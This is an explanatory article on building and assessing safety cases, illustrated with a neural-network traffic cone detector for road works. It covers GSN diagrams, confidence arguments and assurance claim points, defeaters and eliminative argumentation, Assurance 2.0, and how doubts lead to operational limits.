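# Estimating confidence in safety cases and using it to set operational limits

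## What a safety case claims and what confidence in it means

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why people can consider a system safe enough for a particular purpose and environment. Nuclear plant and railway operators write them, as do military equipment suppliers and, more recently, makers of automated vehicles and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). When the argument also covers other properties, such as security, engineers usually call it an assurance case. The definition in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a standard for drawing such arguments, limits the claim to "a defined application in a defined environment". A delivery robot may be safe enough in a fenced warehouse but not on a pavement, so each use needs its own case.

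Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the idea of a safety case to a weakness in older methods. Regulators used to investigate accidents and then prescribe practices that would prevent a repeat, which works well for building codes but does little for a system unlike its predecessors. Later guidelines list objectives instead. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial airplanes, has 71 objectives for the most critical software, but it does not explain why meeting them is enough, which a safety case has to do.

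### A small example

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) use the example of a camera component that must detect traffic cones at highway road works. The component uses a neural network and is part of a driving function called Construction Zone Assist. In its test it found 2,334 of the 2,440 cones present, so its recall, the share of real cones it found, was 95.66%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends recall where misses are the main danger. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and of the two measures, only precision would reveal a detector that keeps reporting cones on an empty road.

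Suppose that the safety requirement is a recall of at least 95%. A small safety case for the component, written out in words, could then look like this:

- Goal G1, the top claim: The cone detector is safe enough for use in Construction Zone Assist.
- Context C1, attached to G1: Highway road works, by day and by night, without fog or snow.
- Strategy S1, below G1: Argument over weaknesses of the neural network and weaknesses of the data.
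- Goal G2, below S1: The detector finds at least 95% of the cones.
- Solution Sn1, below G2: Test report (2,334 cones found, 106 missed).
- Assumption A1, attached to G2: The people who labelled the test images marked every cone correctly.
- Goal G3, below S1: The test images are representative of the road works described in C1.
- Solution Sn2, below G3: Comparison of the test images with a survey of road works.

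The split between network and data follows Herd and Heinemann; the wording and the 95% are illustrative. The labels come from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. A goal holds a claim, which is a statement about the system that is true or false, so it must be written as a full sentence. A solution points to an item of evidence, such as a report, and makes no claim itself. A strategy describes how the claims below it support the claim above, and an assumption is a statement that the author has deliberately left without support. In the drawn version, arrows with solid heads mark support and arrows with hollow heads mark context. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath where they are attached, so G2 and G3 both concern road works without fog or snow even though neither mentions the weather.

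By placing G2 and G3 under G1, the author asserts that G1 is true if both of them are. The reader is free to reject this argument step, and SCSC states that using the notation does not establish the truth of an argument. There is good reason to object here, because the detector could find 95% of the cones while regularly missing the ones nearest the vehicle's lane. Rushby calls such steps inductive, meaning that they can support a conclusion strongly without proving it. In his example, engineers show that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The conclusion that it is safe in every mode depends on there being no further mode. He also finds little logical difference between an assumption and any other supporting claim, since the conclusion needs all of them to be true. The practical difference is that nobody has yet offered evidence for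 the assumption.

### Failure rate, confidence and confidence score

In this field, confidence is the degree of justified belief that a claim is true. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) starts from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026, which defines assurance as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. An engineer may feel sure of G2 after years of work on the detector, but that belief is justified only to the extent that the engineer can show grounds for it.

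Confidence in a claim is different from a probability stated inside the claim. G2 allows the detector to miss up to 5% of the cones. That failure rate is a property of the detector on the road, while confidence in G2 depends on what the assessor knows about the detector, and can be high or low whatever rate the claim allows. With the same test data, an assessor could be almost certain that the detector finds at least 90% of the cones and rather less certain that it finds at least 95%. In the test, the detector missed 106 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.66%. A detector whose true recall was exactly 95% would miss 122 on average, but in roughly 7 out of 100 such tests it would miss 106 or fewer by luck. The measured recall therefore meets the requirement by only a small margin.

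Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, use a stop-sign example to distinguish a target failure probability from confidence that the target is met. Their target is a probability below 0.002 that a component misses a stop sign without giving a warning, and they want to be 99.99% confident that the component meets it. On a test set of 100,000 images with stop signs, a failure rate of 0.002 would mean 200 misses. The component must miss fewer than 149 to reach the required confidence, because a component that doesn't meet the target could still miss fewer than 200 by chance. Assessors of the protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B also used a numerical target, at most one failure in 10,000 demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian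 Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 test demands for 99% confidence in such a bound.

Engineers also use the word "confidence" for the score between 0 and 1 that a neural network attaches to each object it detects. This score applies to a single detection, so a score of 0.9 on one cone does not mean that the component finds 90% of all cones, nor does it measure belief in G2. The developer picks a threshold and discards every detection that scores below it. *Detecting Traffic Lights by Single Shot Detection* (2018) varies this threshold to show how misses trade off against false alarms. A recall of 95.66% therefore applies to only one threshold, and a developer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms can expect more missed cones.

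Confidence scores for single outputs can still matter to a safety case. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe an emergency braking system that attaches confidence levels to the positions of nearby vehicles and checks again before braking when confidence is low. Kläs and colleagues go further and give numerical credit for warnings about single outputs. In their example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures in a test. They credit it with catching only 30%, a cautious lower bound, because the test result may be partly luck. A low score on one image therefore counts in the safety case only after someone has tested how well low scores predict errors.

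### Where doubt comes from

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts the weaknesses of assurance cases into insufficient evidence, insufficient knowledge and gaps in reasoning. For the cone detector, it helps to add wrong assumptions and changes in the environment as separate categories, because they need different remedies.

Evidence can be weak because there is too little of it or because it lacks detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor does not know which kind it was. Their calculations show that even reading such a log pessimistically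 can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

When the gap is in the reasoning, the evidence may be plentiful and correct but still not bear on the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives the example of an evaluation of an earlier version of the system. Averages can create the same kind of gap. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on nearly 25,000 people in driving images and measured an overall recall of 0.653. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 people and missed 17, for an estimated recall of 0.25 after a small adjustment for the scarcity of data. The overall figure is precise but provides almost no support for a claim about fog. Twenty-two cases are enough to suspect that the detector does much worse in those conditions, but far too few to establish how much worse.

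Assumption A1, on the labels, matters because recall would fall below 95% if only 17 of the 2,334 cones counted as found were in fact misses. Kläs and colleagues calculate the effect of label errors for their stop signs. They suppose that one label in 1,000 is wrong and, to be safe, that every wrong label hides a miss. The number of misses at which the component fails its test then drops from 149 to 64. They think few teams could make label errors negligible at reasonable cost, so they include the error rate in the calculation instead of leaving it as an assumption.

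Finally, a case that was sound on the day of release can become unsound later. Herd and Heinemann mention drifting data, revised requirements and new technology in the surrounding system as possible causes. Rueß and Burton stress that automated vehicles work in an open environment, where conditions change and nobody can list them all in advance. For example, a road authority might introduce a new design of traffic cone.

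### The conditions of use

Engineers deal with an open environment partly by limiting the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is designed to work. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). Context C1 is a very small ODD. The safety case's claims hold only inside it, and the test data have to come from it.

A vehicle may leave its ODD by accident. The stop-sign detector of Kläs and colleagues is meant for public streets in Germany, but a car can cross into France. Since nobody has properly tested the detector outside its ODD, they assume that it always fails there. If 0.05% of its uses fall outside, those uses account for a quarter of the permitted failure probability of 0.002, and testing has to show a failure rate of about 0.0015 or lower on the rest. The claim that the vehicle stays inside its ODD therefore needs evidence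 too. An operational limit is any restriction on where, when, how or by whom a system may be used, and the boundary of the ODD is the most familiar kind in automated driving.

Salako and Muhammad explain that two vehicle standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, while ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when a function is not good enough for the situation. The 106 missed cones may well be the second kind, because a camera and computer that are working properly can still miss a cone that stands behind another one.

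### Estimates in words and in numbers

An assessor can express confidence qualitatively, by giving reasons. For the cone detector, the assessor might write that confidence in G2 is fairly high because the test was large, but confidence in G3 is moderate because few images show heavy rain. A quantitative estimate gives a number, such as a 90% probability that G2 is true. Some methods use several numbers, such as subjective logic, which has separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

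When assessors express confidence in words, readers can still see the reasons for it, but the words are hard to combine across a large argument, and two assessors may mean different things by "moderate". Numbers can be combined and adjusted gradually as data arrive, but they can look more exact than the judgement behind them. Diemert and Weber (2025), in *Certus*, attribute the limited use of numerical methods to problems of interpretation, subjectivity, scale, trustworthiness and the handling of counter-arguments. They propose a method between the two, in which assessors use vague but meaningful words, and a program translates these into fuzzy sets (sets with gradual boundaries) and combines them by rules that the user can inspect.

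*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a warning by Graydon and Holloway of NASA that quantitative methods need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for deciding whether a dangerous system goes into service. It also reports a reply from Bloomfield and Rushby, who assign probabilities only to arguments that reviewers have already judged valid and sound, and who choose those probabilities conservatively. Reviewing the argument first seems right, because a calculation that starts from Sn1 cannot reveal that G1 needed a further claim about cones near the lane.

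### Who needs the estimate

The manager who decides on release needs an estimate for G1, the top claim, and the confidence required depends on how much harm an error could do. Engineers get more use from the estimates for the claims below it. If G3 is the weakest point, images from different road works will add much more confidence than another thousand from the same few. Herd and Heinemann also mention regulators and auditors, who may prefer periodic summaries with a record of how each decision was made, and fleet operators, who need to know soon when confidence drops so that they can add human oversight or rule out certain situations.

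Separate estimates for each condition help developers set operational limits. In the *CUBICS* study, Herd and colleagues say that developers should improve a detector that is clearly too weak in some situation, but should test further first if it seems adequate on very little data. For fog at dawn or dusk, they would accept either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data in them.

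None of these decisions is final. Continuous assurance means keeping a safety case valid throughout a system's life by checking it against new evidence and acting on the result. The evidence may come from shadow mode, in which a component runs in a real vehicle without controlling it, or from safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim. It may also come from a change to the system itself. If the manufacturer moves the camera to a new position behind the windscreen, Sn1 is a report on the old configuration, and G2 needs a new test even though the wording of the diagram is the same.

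## Recording why each step should be believed: assurance claim points

The diagram of the cone detector's safety case places Sn1, the test report, below G2 but gives no reason for believing that the report is good enough. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed a fixed place for such reasons. It divides a safety case into two arguments, together called an assured safety argument. The safety argument covers how the developers have dealt with each hazard, and the confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the safety argument.

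An assurance claim point connects the safety argument to the confidence argument. It is a small, named black square that the author draws on a link in the safety argument. The reasons for believing that link appear under the same name in the confidence argument. Version 3 of the GSN standard adopted the mark, and according to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), authors may also put it on an item itself, such as a report or an assumption.

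### The trouble with a single argument

Hawkins and colleagues were responding to safety cases that mixed both kinds of reasoning. Writers included anything that might bear on safety, some of it just in case. The arguments grew so long and rambling that necessary claims went missing and reviewers overlooked weak points. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, connects this lack of focus with the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and concluded that a properly prepared one would have prevented the loss. Mixed arguments were only part of the problem. Haddon-Cave also found the case full of errors and called it a paperwork exercise, and a different layout would not have fixed those faults.

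To fix this, Hawkins and colleagues require every goal in the safety argument to be a claim about the system or one of its parts. In the cone example, G2 stays because it is about the detector. G3 is about the test images, so it moves, together with Sn2, into the confidence argument for the link between G2 and Sn1. Assumption A1 is about the people who labelled the images, so it moves there too and becomes a claim that somebody has to support. This leaves only the claim about recall under G1, which makes it easier to notice that a claim about cones near the lane is missing.

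### What the attached argument must show

Where a link joins lower claims to a higher one, the confidence argument must show that the lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the higher one. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical insulin pump, whose safety is inferred from claims that the developers have dealt with each hazard. Safety engineers widely accept this kind of inference, so a short confidence argument is enough. They have no such tradition of accepting the step from "finds at least 95% of the cones" to "safe enough", so that step needs a longer argument.

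Context and assumptions need a different defence. The author must show that each item is appropriate for every claim beneath it and trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. For example, a hazard list for the insulin pump must fit this pump and the way patients use it, and it must be complete.

Evidence must also be appropriate and trustworthy. If a stress test report supports a claim about a component, the confidence argument has to show that this type of test can support the claim and that the testers followed the procedure. Hawkins and colleagues find trustworthiness generally easier to argue than appropriateness. They keep the two separate so that safety case writers pay attention to both.

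A sceptical reader should come to believe that each assertion has good grounds, that the developers have identified the remaining uncertainties, and that these are too small to cause concern. The grounds usually concern test plans, tools and records. An author can stop breaking the grounds down once no reasonable observer would deny that the cited document counts in favour of the claim.

### Assurance deficits

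Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence. A deficit differs from a known fault because nobody knows what the missing evidence would show. For example, if programmers claim that a function always returns a value but nobody has checked the code for endless loops, the check might confirm the claim or refute it. Developers can therefore also use a list of deficits to decide where to look for evidence against their own case.

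To find deficits, the author asks how each assertion could be false. A software test, for example, can mislead because the test cases do not capture the requirement or leave parts of the program untested. The standard for judging the results may be wrong. Testers may depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, and the results can be corrupted before anyone analyses them.

Developers can respond to a deficit by changing the design, for example by adding a hardware backup for software that they cannot verify well enough. They can also add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, strengthen the confidence argument with further tests, or limit the conditions in which the system may be used. They can therefore set an operational limit from a written list of gaps, before anyone has calculated a level of confidence.

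No developer can remove every deficit, since there is always another test to run. Hawkins and colleagues accept a deficit when the effort put into reducing it is in proportion to its risk. Experts judge how likely the assertion is to be false and how much that would weaken the main argument. In the paper's template, the developer must show that evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, that the gap matters little to the rest of the case, or both.

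The insulin pump example includes the possibility that a word processor might have corrupted the design document. Nobody has reported such a defect in the program, and tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document. The tests are the better reason to dismiss the concern, because an absence of reports means little unless somebody would have noticed the defect and reported it.

### A confidence argument for the cone test

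Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, put assurance claim points into a safety case for a pedestrian detector. One point asks whether the test data are sufficient, and another asks whether the results obtained from them support the performance claim. A confidence argument for the cone test can draw on both questions. The checks below are illustrative:

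- ACP1, on the link from G2 to Sn1: The test report is sufficient evidence that the detector finds at least 95% of the cones.
- Claim CC1: The test used the same network, camera and camera position as the vehicle. Evidence: build records.
- Claim CC2: The labels are correct. Evidence: a second team checked 500 randomly chosen cones from the 2,334 counted as found, and discovered no error.
- Claim CC3 (formerly G3): The test images are representative of the road works described in C1. Evidence: comparison with a survey of road works.
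- Claim CC4: The test set is independent of the training data. Evidence: site records, with no road works appearing in both sets.
- Claim CC5: The images contain enough partly hidden cones to expose a detector that fails on them. Evidence: a count of hidden and visible cones.
- Deficit D1: Few of the images show heavy rain.

CC1 and CC2 concern the trustworthiness of the report, while CC3, CC4 and CC5 concern its appropriateness. When the manufacturer moves the camera, CC1 becomes false, and a reader can see why Sn1 no longer supports G2.

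The check behind CC2 must be large enough to rule out 17 hidden misses, the number that would bring recall below 95%. Finding no errors in a check of 500 cones gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of the labels are wrong, or about 14 of the 2,334. With a check of 100 cones, the same result could not rule out nearly 70 wrong labels.

CC4 matters because video frames taken a fraction of a second apart show almost the same scene. If one frame goes into training and the next into the test, the detector can score well on a scene it has effectively seen before. Recording the training and test data at separate sites prevents this, but Burton and colleagues warn that the test data are still likely to share the biases of the training data. For instance, if the developer recorded all the sites in one summer, both sets would lack winter light.

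The reason for CC5 is an experiment in the same paper, in which Burton and colleagues covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 street images. They had picked out ten internal features of the network that responded mainly to that part of the body. These were active in more than 80% of cases when the lower body was visible and in 25% or fewer when it was hidden. An overall test score would not reveal that a detector depends so heavily on legs. Cones may pose a similar problem. In a simulated drive by Herd and Heinemann, the detector missed several cones, probably because they stood in front of one another.

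Whether D1 is acceptable depends on the claim. Suppose only one cone in a hundred stands in heavy rain. The detector could miss half of those and still find about 95.2% overall, so G2 depends little on the gap. G1 depends on it much more, because a car that drives through road works in heavy rain meets every cone there in heavy rain. The author also cannot say that bad results are unlikely, because the pedestrian detector in the *CUBICS* study did poorly in fog. The developer should therefore collect more images or exclude heavy rain from C1. If the developer excludes it, the safety argument needs a new claim that the function recognises heavy rain and switches itself off.

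### Which links, how deep, and who writes

Ideally, every assertion in the safety argument would have its own confidence argument. Hawkins and colleagues concede that this may be impractical for a large case and would start with the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. In the cone example, the link from G2 to Sn1 is an obvious place for an assurance claim point, since the whole claim about recall depends on one report. The step up to G1 deserves one as well.

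Hawkins later based the choice of where to write confidence arguments on specific challenges. After adding each level of the argument, the developers ask what could seriously undermine it. They can respond to a challenge by writing a confidence argument, rebutting it, changing the system or the argument, monitoring for problems in service, or writing an operational argument, attached at an operational claim point, about how people will use the system. Hawkins works through the top level of an infusion pump's safety case and finds five challenges, of which only two lead to confidence arguments. One is about whether the design document matches the pump as manufactured, and the other is about whether the list of hazards is complete. This seems better than covering every link, because each confidence argument addresses a doubt that somebody has stated, though it relies on the developers thinking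 of the right doubts.

The amount of detail recorded should depend on how serious an error would be. Hawkins advises developers to keep the detail proportionate and leave out trivial challenges. For CC4, a list of recording sites may be enough, while CC3 may need a detailed comparison of weather, light and road layout.

Developers are best placed to write the confidence argument, since the engineers who collected the images know where they came from. But developers also have a stake in a favourable answer, so Hawkins has them challenge their own case as they build it and brings in independent reviewers afterwards. Leaving all the criticism to reviewers would encourage developers to look only for supporting evidence, and problems would be found when the design was already hard to change. Herd and colleagues suggest that if a supplier provides the detector, an assurance claim point could be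 the interface between the two organisations' arguments.

### Objections and replies

The method requires more writing. The top level of the insulin pump argument has five assurance claim points, and the part that Hawkins and colleagues develop below one of its claims has another five. They report from early experience that the core safety argument became smaller and clearer, but they give no measurements, and a smaller core does not mean less work in total. A more convincing answer to the extra work is to write fewer confidence arguments. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) gives an example of a link that needs none, because the only possible doubt is whether the argument covers every hazard in the hazard log, and a reviewer will check that anyway.

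Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal, also criticises its treatment of context. Under the GSN standard, context must not serve as support for a claim. In an assured safety argument, however, attaching a hazard list as context amounts to claiming that the list is complete and correct. Graydon imagines two reviewers who divide a large case between them. One takes the list as an explanation of the term "hazard list" and sees nothing to check. The other assumes that someone has already checked it. The system could then enter service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

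Graydon's solution is to use context only for definitions, so that a reader could replace each defined term with its definition without changing the argument. Anything that can be true or false needs its own claim. Under this rule, C1 in the cone case only defines "road works", and G1 needs a separate goal for the claim that the vehicle uses the detector only at road works. Hawkins has since adopted the definition format for the infusion pump, but still uses confidence arguments to defend documents cited as context. SCSC also allows assurance claim points on context. A team therefore has to agree on one reading of context before it divides up a review.

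In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) reject the separate confidence argument. In their view, justified confidence in every premise and every inference automatically gives confidence in the conclusion. They still require a written justification beside each strategy. Herd and colleagues treat such justifications and assurance claim points as alternative ways of defending a link, so much of the disagreement is about where to put the reasons. A one-sentence justification fits beside the strategy, but the five claims and the deficit behind the cone test would clutter the main diagram.

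### Reasons without an overall level

The word "automatically" is harder to defend, because small doubts can add up. A detector with a true recall of exactly 95% would match the test result by luck about 7 times in 100, and the label check does not rule out about 14 hidden misses. An assessor might accept either doubt alone. But if those 14 misses were real, the cone detector would have missed 120 cones instead of 106. A detector with a true recall of exactly 95% would do that well about 45 times in 100, so the evidence for G2 would be very weak.

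Hawkins and colleagues recognise that overall confidence depends on how the separate arguments relate to each other. Strong evidence in one place can make up for a gap elsewhere, and two lines of argument that look independent can share the same gap. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) asks people who write safety cases for automated vehicles to explain why they chose their assurance claim points and how these points together provide enough confidence. Neither paper gives a rule for combining the points. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave numbers to those who find them useful, so their method produces a set of reasons but no overall level of confidence.

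To get an overall confidence level, an assessor also has to assign a strength to each piece of evidence and each link, and choose a way to combine them. For every link, Herd and colleagues ask how strongly one should believe the upper claim if the lower one is true, and how strongly if it is false. Other researchers attach Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities) to the assurance claim points themselves.

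## Looking for reasons to doubt the argument: defeaters and structured review

Before assigning strengths to the parts of an argument, an assessor should check whether the argument holds at all. The usual way is to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. The confidence argument for the cone test already addresses several defeaters. For example, CC2, the claim that the labels are correct, addresses the possibility that some are wrong.

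### Three kinds of defeater

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, sort defeaters by what they attack. For the cone detector, one of each kind could be:

- Rebutting defeater, against the claim G2: The detector misses most cones that have fallen over, and these make up a tenth of all cones.
- Undermining defeater, against the evidence Sn1: The testers ran an older version of the network than the one in the vehicle.
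- Undercutting defeater, against the inference from Sn1 to G2: The test images show only newly opened road works, where the cones are still clean.

If the detector misses most fallen cones, recall is below 95% and G2 is false. The developer then has to change the detector or the claim. If the testers ran the wrong version, or photographed only clean cones, G2 may still be true, but the test report is no longer a good reason to believe it. A new test could be enough to fix this.

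### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and colleagues build on an idea of Francis Bacon's, that people gain confidence in a hypothesis by ruling out the ways in which it could be false. Applied to a safety case, the method has five steps:

1. Write down the claim, the evidence and the rule that leads from one to the other.
2. List the defeaters of each kind.
3. Look for evidence that each defeater is false.
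4. If a defeater turns out to be true, change the system or the claim.
5. Count how many defeaters the evidence has eliminated.

The worked example is a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so gross that every run through the block fails. One successful test has passed through blocks 1, 2 and 4. There are four rebutting defeaters, one for each block, and the test eliminates three of them. The argument relies on the rule that a block which has run successfully once contains no such error. The only undercutting defeater is that this rule might be invalid, and it is eliminated because the rule follows from the definition of the error. Three undermining defeaters remain open: the method of judging the test may be unreliable, the results may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be wrong. In total, the developers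 have eliminated four of the eight defeaters.

Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4/8 and call it a Baconian probability. It isn't an ordinary fraction, because reducing it to 1/2 would hide the four doubts that are still open. A score of 0/8 would mean only that nobody had eliminated any defeaters yet, not that the claim was false. To score a higher claim, the assessor pools the defeaters of the claims below it, adds any that apply only to the higher claim, and counts shared ones once. If none are shared, and the developers have eliminated i of m defeaters for one lower claim, j of n for another and k of the p that apply only to the higher claim, the score is (i + j + k)/(m + n + p).

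The fourth step can produce an operational limit. If tests show that a system sometimes fails in the cold, the developer can repair it or tell users not to operate it below freezing. That limit narrows the claim, so the failed tests no longer count against it.

A Baconian score can differ greatly from an ordinary probability. Suppose that one block in a thousand contains a gross error. The probability that the program has no such errors is then 0.996 before any testing and 0.999 after the single test, while the Baconian score for the rebutting defeaters rises from 0/4 to 3/4. Goodenough and colleagues prefer their measure because it shows what the test contributed. But a manager deciding on release would also want to know that the program was very probably free of gross errors from the start. Goodenough and colleagues suggest putting such a probability inside the claim and then listing reasons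 to doubt it.

### Why 8 out of 10 can be worse than 3 out of 5

Suppose two teams review the link between G2 and the cone test report, and any doubt on their lists would make the report worthless if true. The first team lists ten doubts and resolves the eight easiest. It leaves open whether training images got into the test set (20% likely) and whether the testers ran the wrong version of the network (10% likely). The second team lists five doubts. It resolves the two that the first team left open and a third about wrong labels, but leaves open a fault in the counting program (2% likely) and a mix-up of camera settings (1% likely).

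If the doubts are independent, the chance that at least one open doubt is true is 28% for the first team (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) and about 3% for the second (1 − 0.98 × 0.99). Yet the first team has the higher score, 8/10 compared with 3/5.

A team can also raise its score without doing any more work. If the second team splits its doubt about labels into six, one for each recording site, its score rises from 3/5 to 8/10 while the same two doubts stay open. Goodenough and colleagues show a similar effect in their program. If their argument covers the two possible paths through the code instead of the four blocks, the same test scores 1/2 instead of 3/4, with one doubt left either way. They conclude that scores from different arguments cannot be compared, and concede that a better count would account for how likely or important each defeater is.

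The score is therefore useful mainly for tracking progress through one fixed list. The open doubts matter more for deciding what to do next. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes that developers order these doubts by four factors: the effect on confidence in the top claim, the effect on the soundness of the argument, the probability that the doubt is justified, and the effort needed to settle it. Based on the first three factors, the first team should start with the training images.

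### How Assurance 2.0 treats doubts

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework, requires indefeasible confidence in the top claim rather than a count of doubts. Assessors must be confident that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt would change their minds. Nobody could confirm the second condition if it were taken literally. In practice, *Assurance 2.0* requires assessors to search thoroughly for doubts and make a deliberate decision about each one they find.

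*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives rules for how a defeater affects the claim it attacks. A claim can be true, false or unsupported, where "unsupported" means the case does not currently establish it.

| State of the defeater | Effect on the attacked claim | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet investigated | Unsupported | Investigate |
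| Sustained (shown to be true) | Unsupported | Change the system or the case, or accept the risk |
| Refuted (shown to be false) | None | Keep the defeater as a comment |
| Accepted as a residual risk | None | Record why the risk is tolerable |

A higher claim counts as true only if everything below it does, so a single unresolved doubt about the test images also leaves G1 unsupported. A sustained defeater normally makes a claim unsupported rather than false, because it may show only that the argument is bad. The exception is what Bloomfield and colleagues call an exact defeater, the precise negation of the claim. If an exact defeater is true, the claim is false. An assessor can use exact defeaters to do eliminative argumentation within Assurance 2.0.

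Developers can refute a defeater by raising a defeater against it. For example, a reviewer might object to CC3 on the grounds that the survey of road works is two years old and the authorities have introduced new cones since then. The developers might reply that the authorities have approved no new cone design in those two years. If the reply is correct, CC3 is as well supported as it was before the objection. The reply has to add a new fact, because simply denying the objection would only restate CC3.

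An objection must be refuted in full. In an example by Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A critic objects that any of the three might soon fail. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb but not for the switch or the wiring, so the claim that the light works is unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues would then extend the case with a claim about future failures.

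Some doubts will remain however long the developers work. They may accept such a doubt as a residual risk if they can justify that it is tolerable, given its likelihood and consequences. Under the rules, the defeater then counts as false. The developers can therefore finish the case, but the top claim can come out as true with a dozen accepted risks beneath it. A manager deciding on release should therefore ask for the list of residual risks along with the result.

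### Does resolving a doubt add confidence or restore it?

Goodenough and colleagues hold that eliminating defeaters is the only way to increase confidence. Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, refuting a defeater only returns the case to where it stood before anyone raised the defeater. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, accommodates more than one view with Certus, a method that works with vague words and has separate rules for eliminative, deductive and strict interpretations.

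Much of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training images got into the cone test. G2 has a 50% chance of being true if they did and a 95% chance if they did not. An assessor who has thought of this possibility starts with 90.5% confidence in G2 (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5), and ruling it out raises that to 95%. An assessor who has not thought of it starts too high, at 95%, drops to 90.5% when a reviewer raises the doubt, and returns to 95% when the developers resolve it.

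A search that finds no serious flaw can also add confidence, if it would probably have found one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw. If reviewers who would find such a flaw four times out of five find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If they would find it only one time in five, it falls to about 17%. Surviving a review should therefore raise confidence in a safety case only to the extent that the review was likely to find serious flaws, which a count of resolved doubts doesn't measure.

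### Review questions and checklists

A reviewer can go through an argument step by step with a fixed set of questions. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, describe such a procedure, called iTest. The reviewer isolates each single step of the argument, with its conclusion, premises and reasoning, and asks four questions about it:

- Is the form proper? For instance, is the conclusion a statement that can be true or false?
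- Are the premises believable and relevant?
- Is the reasoning relevant and consistent with current knowledge?
- Is it justified to accept the conclusion with the confidence required?

Finally, the reviewer puts the steps back together and checks that every step passed and that every branch ends in premises the reviewer believes. In the cone case, the step from G2 to G1 would fail on its reasoning because nothing explains why finding 95% of the cones is safe enough. To answer the last question, the reviewer also needs to know what level of confidence the decision requires, which a search for defeaters alone does not establish.

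*Assurance 2.0* adds the question of whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One way to answer is to take the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtract its probability if the claim is false, and divide the difference by their sum. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.8, which is strong support. If both are 0.9, the result is zero and the evidence does not support the claim, even if it looks impressive. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking the question informally and see little need for exact numbers.

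Checklists are quicker and help reviewers remember known problems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* includes one for arguments that a model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. But reviewers may tick off the items and stop thinking. Holloway and Wasson chose questions over criteria because they suspect that criteria encourage this habit, though they admit they have no empirical basis for this.

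### Studies of finding and recording defeaters

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from published cases to give reviewers a better starting list. They searched two decades of literature and added their own arguments about small drones, which gave them six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven broad categories. These include logical fallacies, such as inferring from two one-minute flights that a battery will last eight minutes; contextual defeaters, such as stronger wind than expected; and problems with the validity of evidence, such as training data for a wind model that leave out the effect of tall buildings. The taxonomy is based on only six arguments and its categories overlap, so it is better suited to prompting ideas than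 to proving that a search was complete.

Finding a doubt is of little use if nobody can later tell why the team dismissed it. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, which they arranged under six headings. A card for deficit D1, the shortage of images in heavy rain, might read:

- What: Recall in heavy rain may be far below 95%. A reviewer noticed this when sorting the test images by weather.
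- When: During the review of the test report, before release.
- Who: A safety engineer and a camera specialist.
- Why: The gap matters little for G2 but a great deal for G1.
- Where: The camera and the neural network, in heavy rain only.
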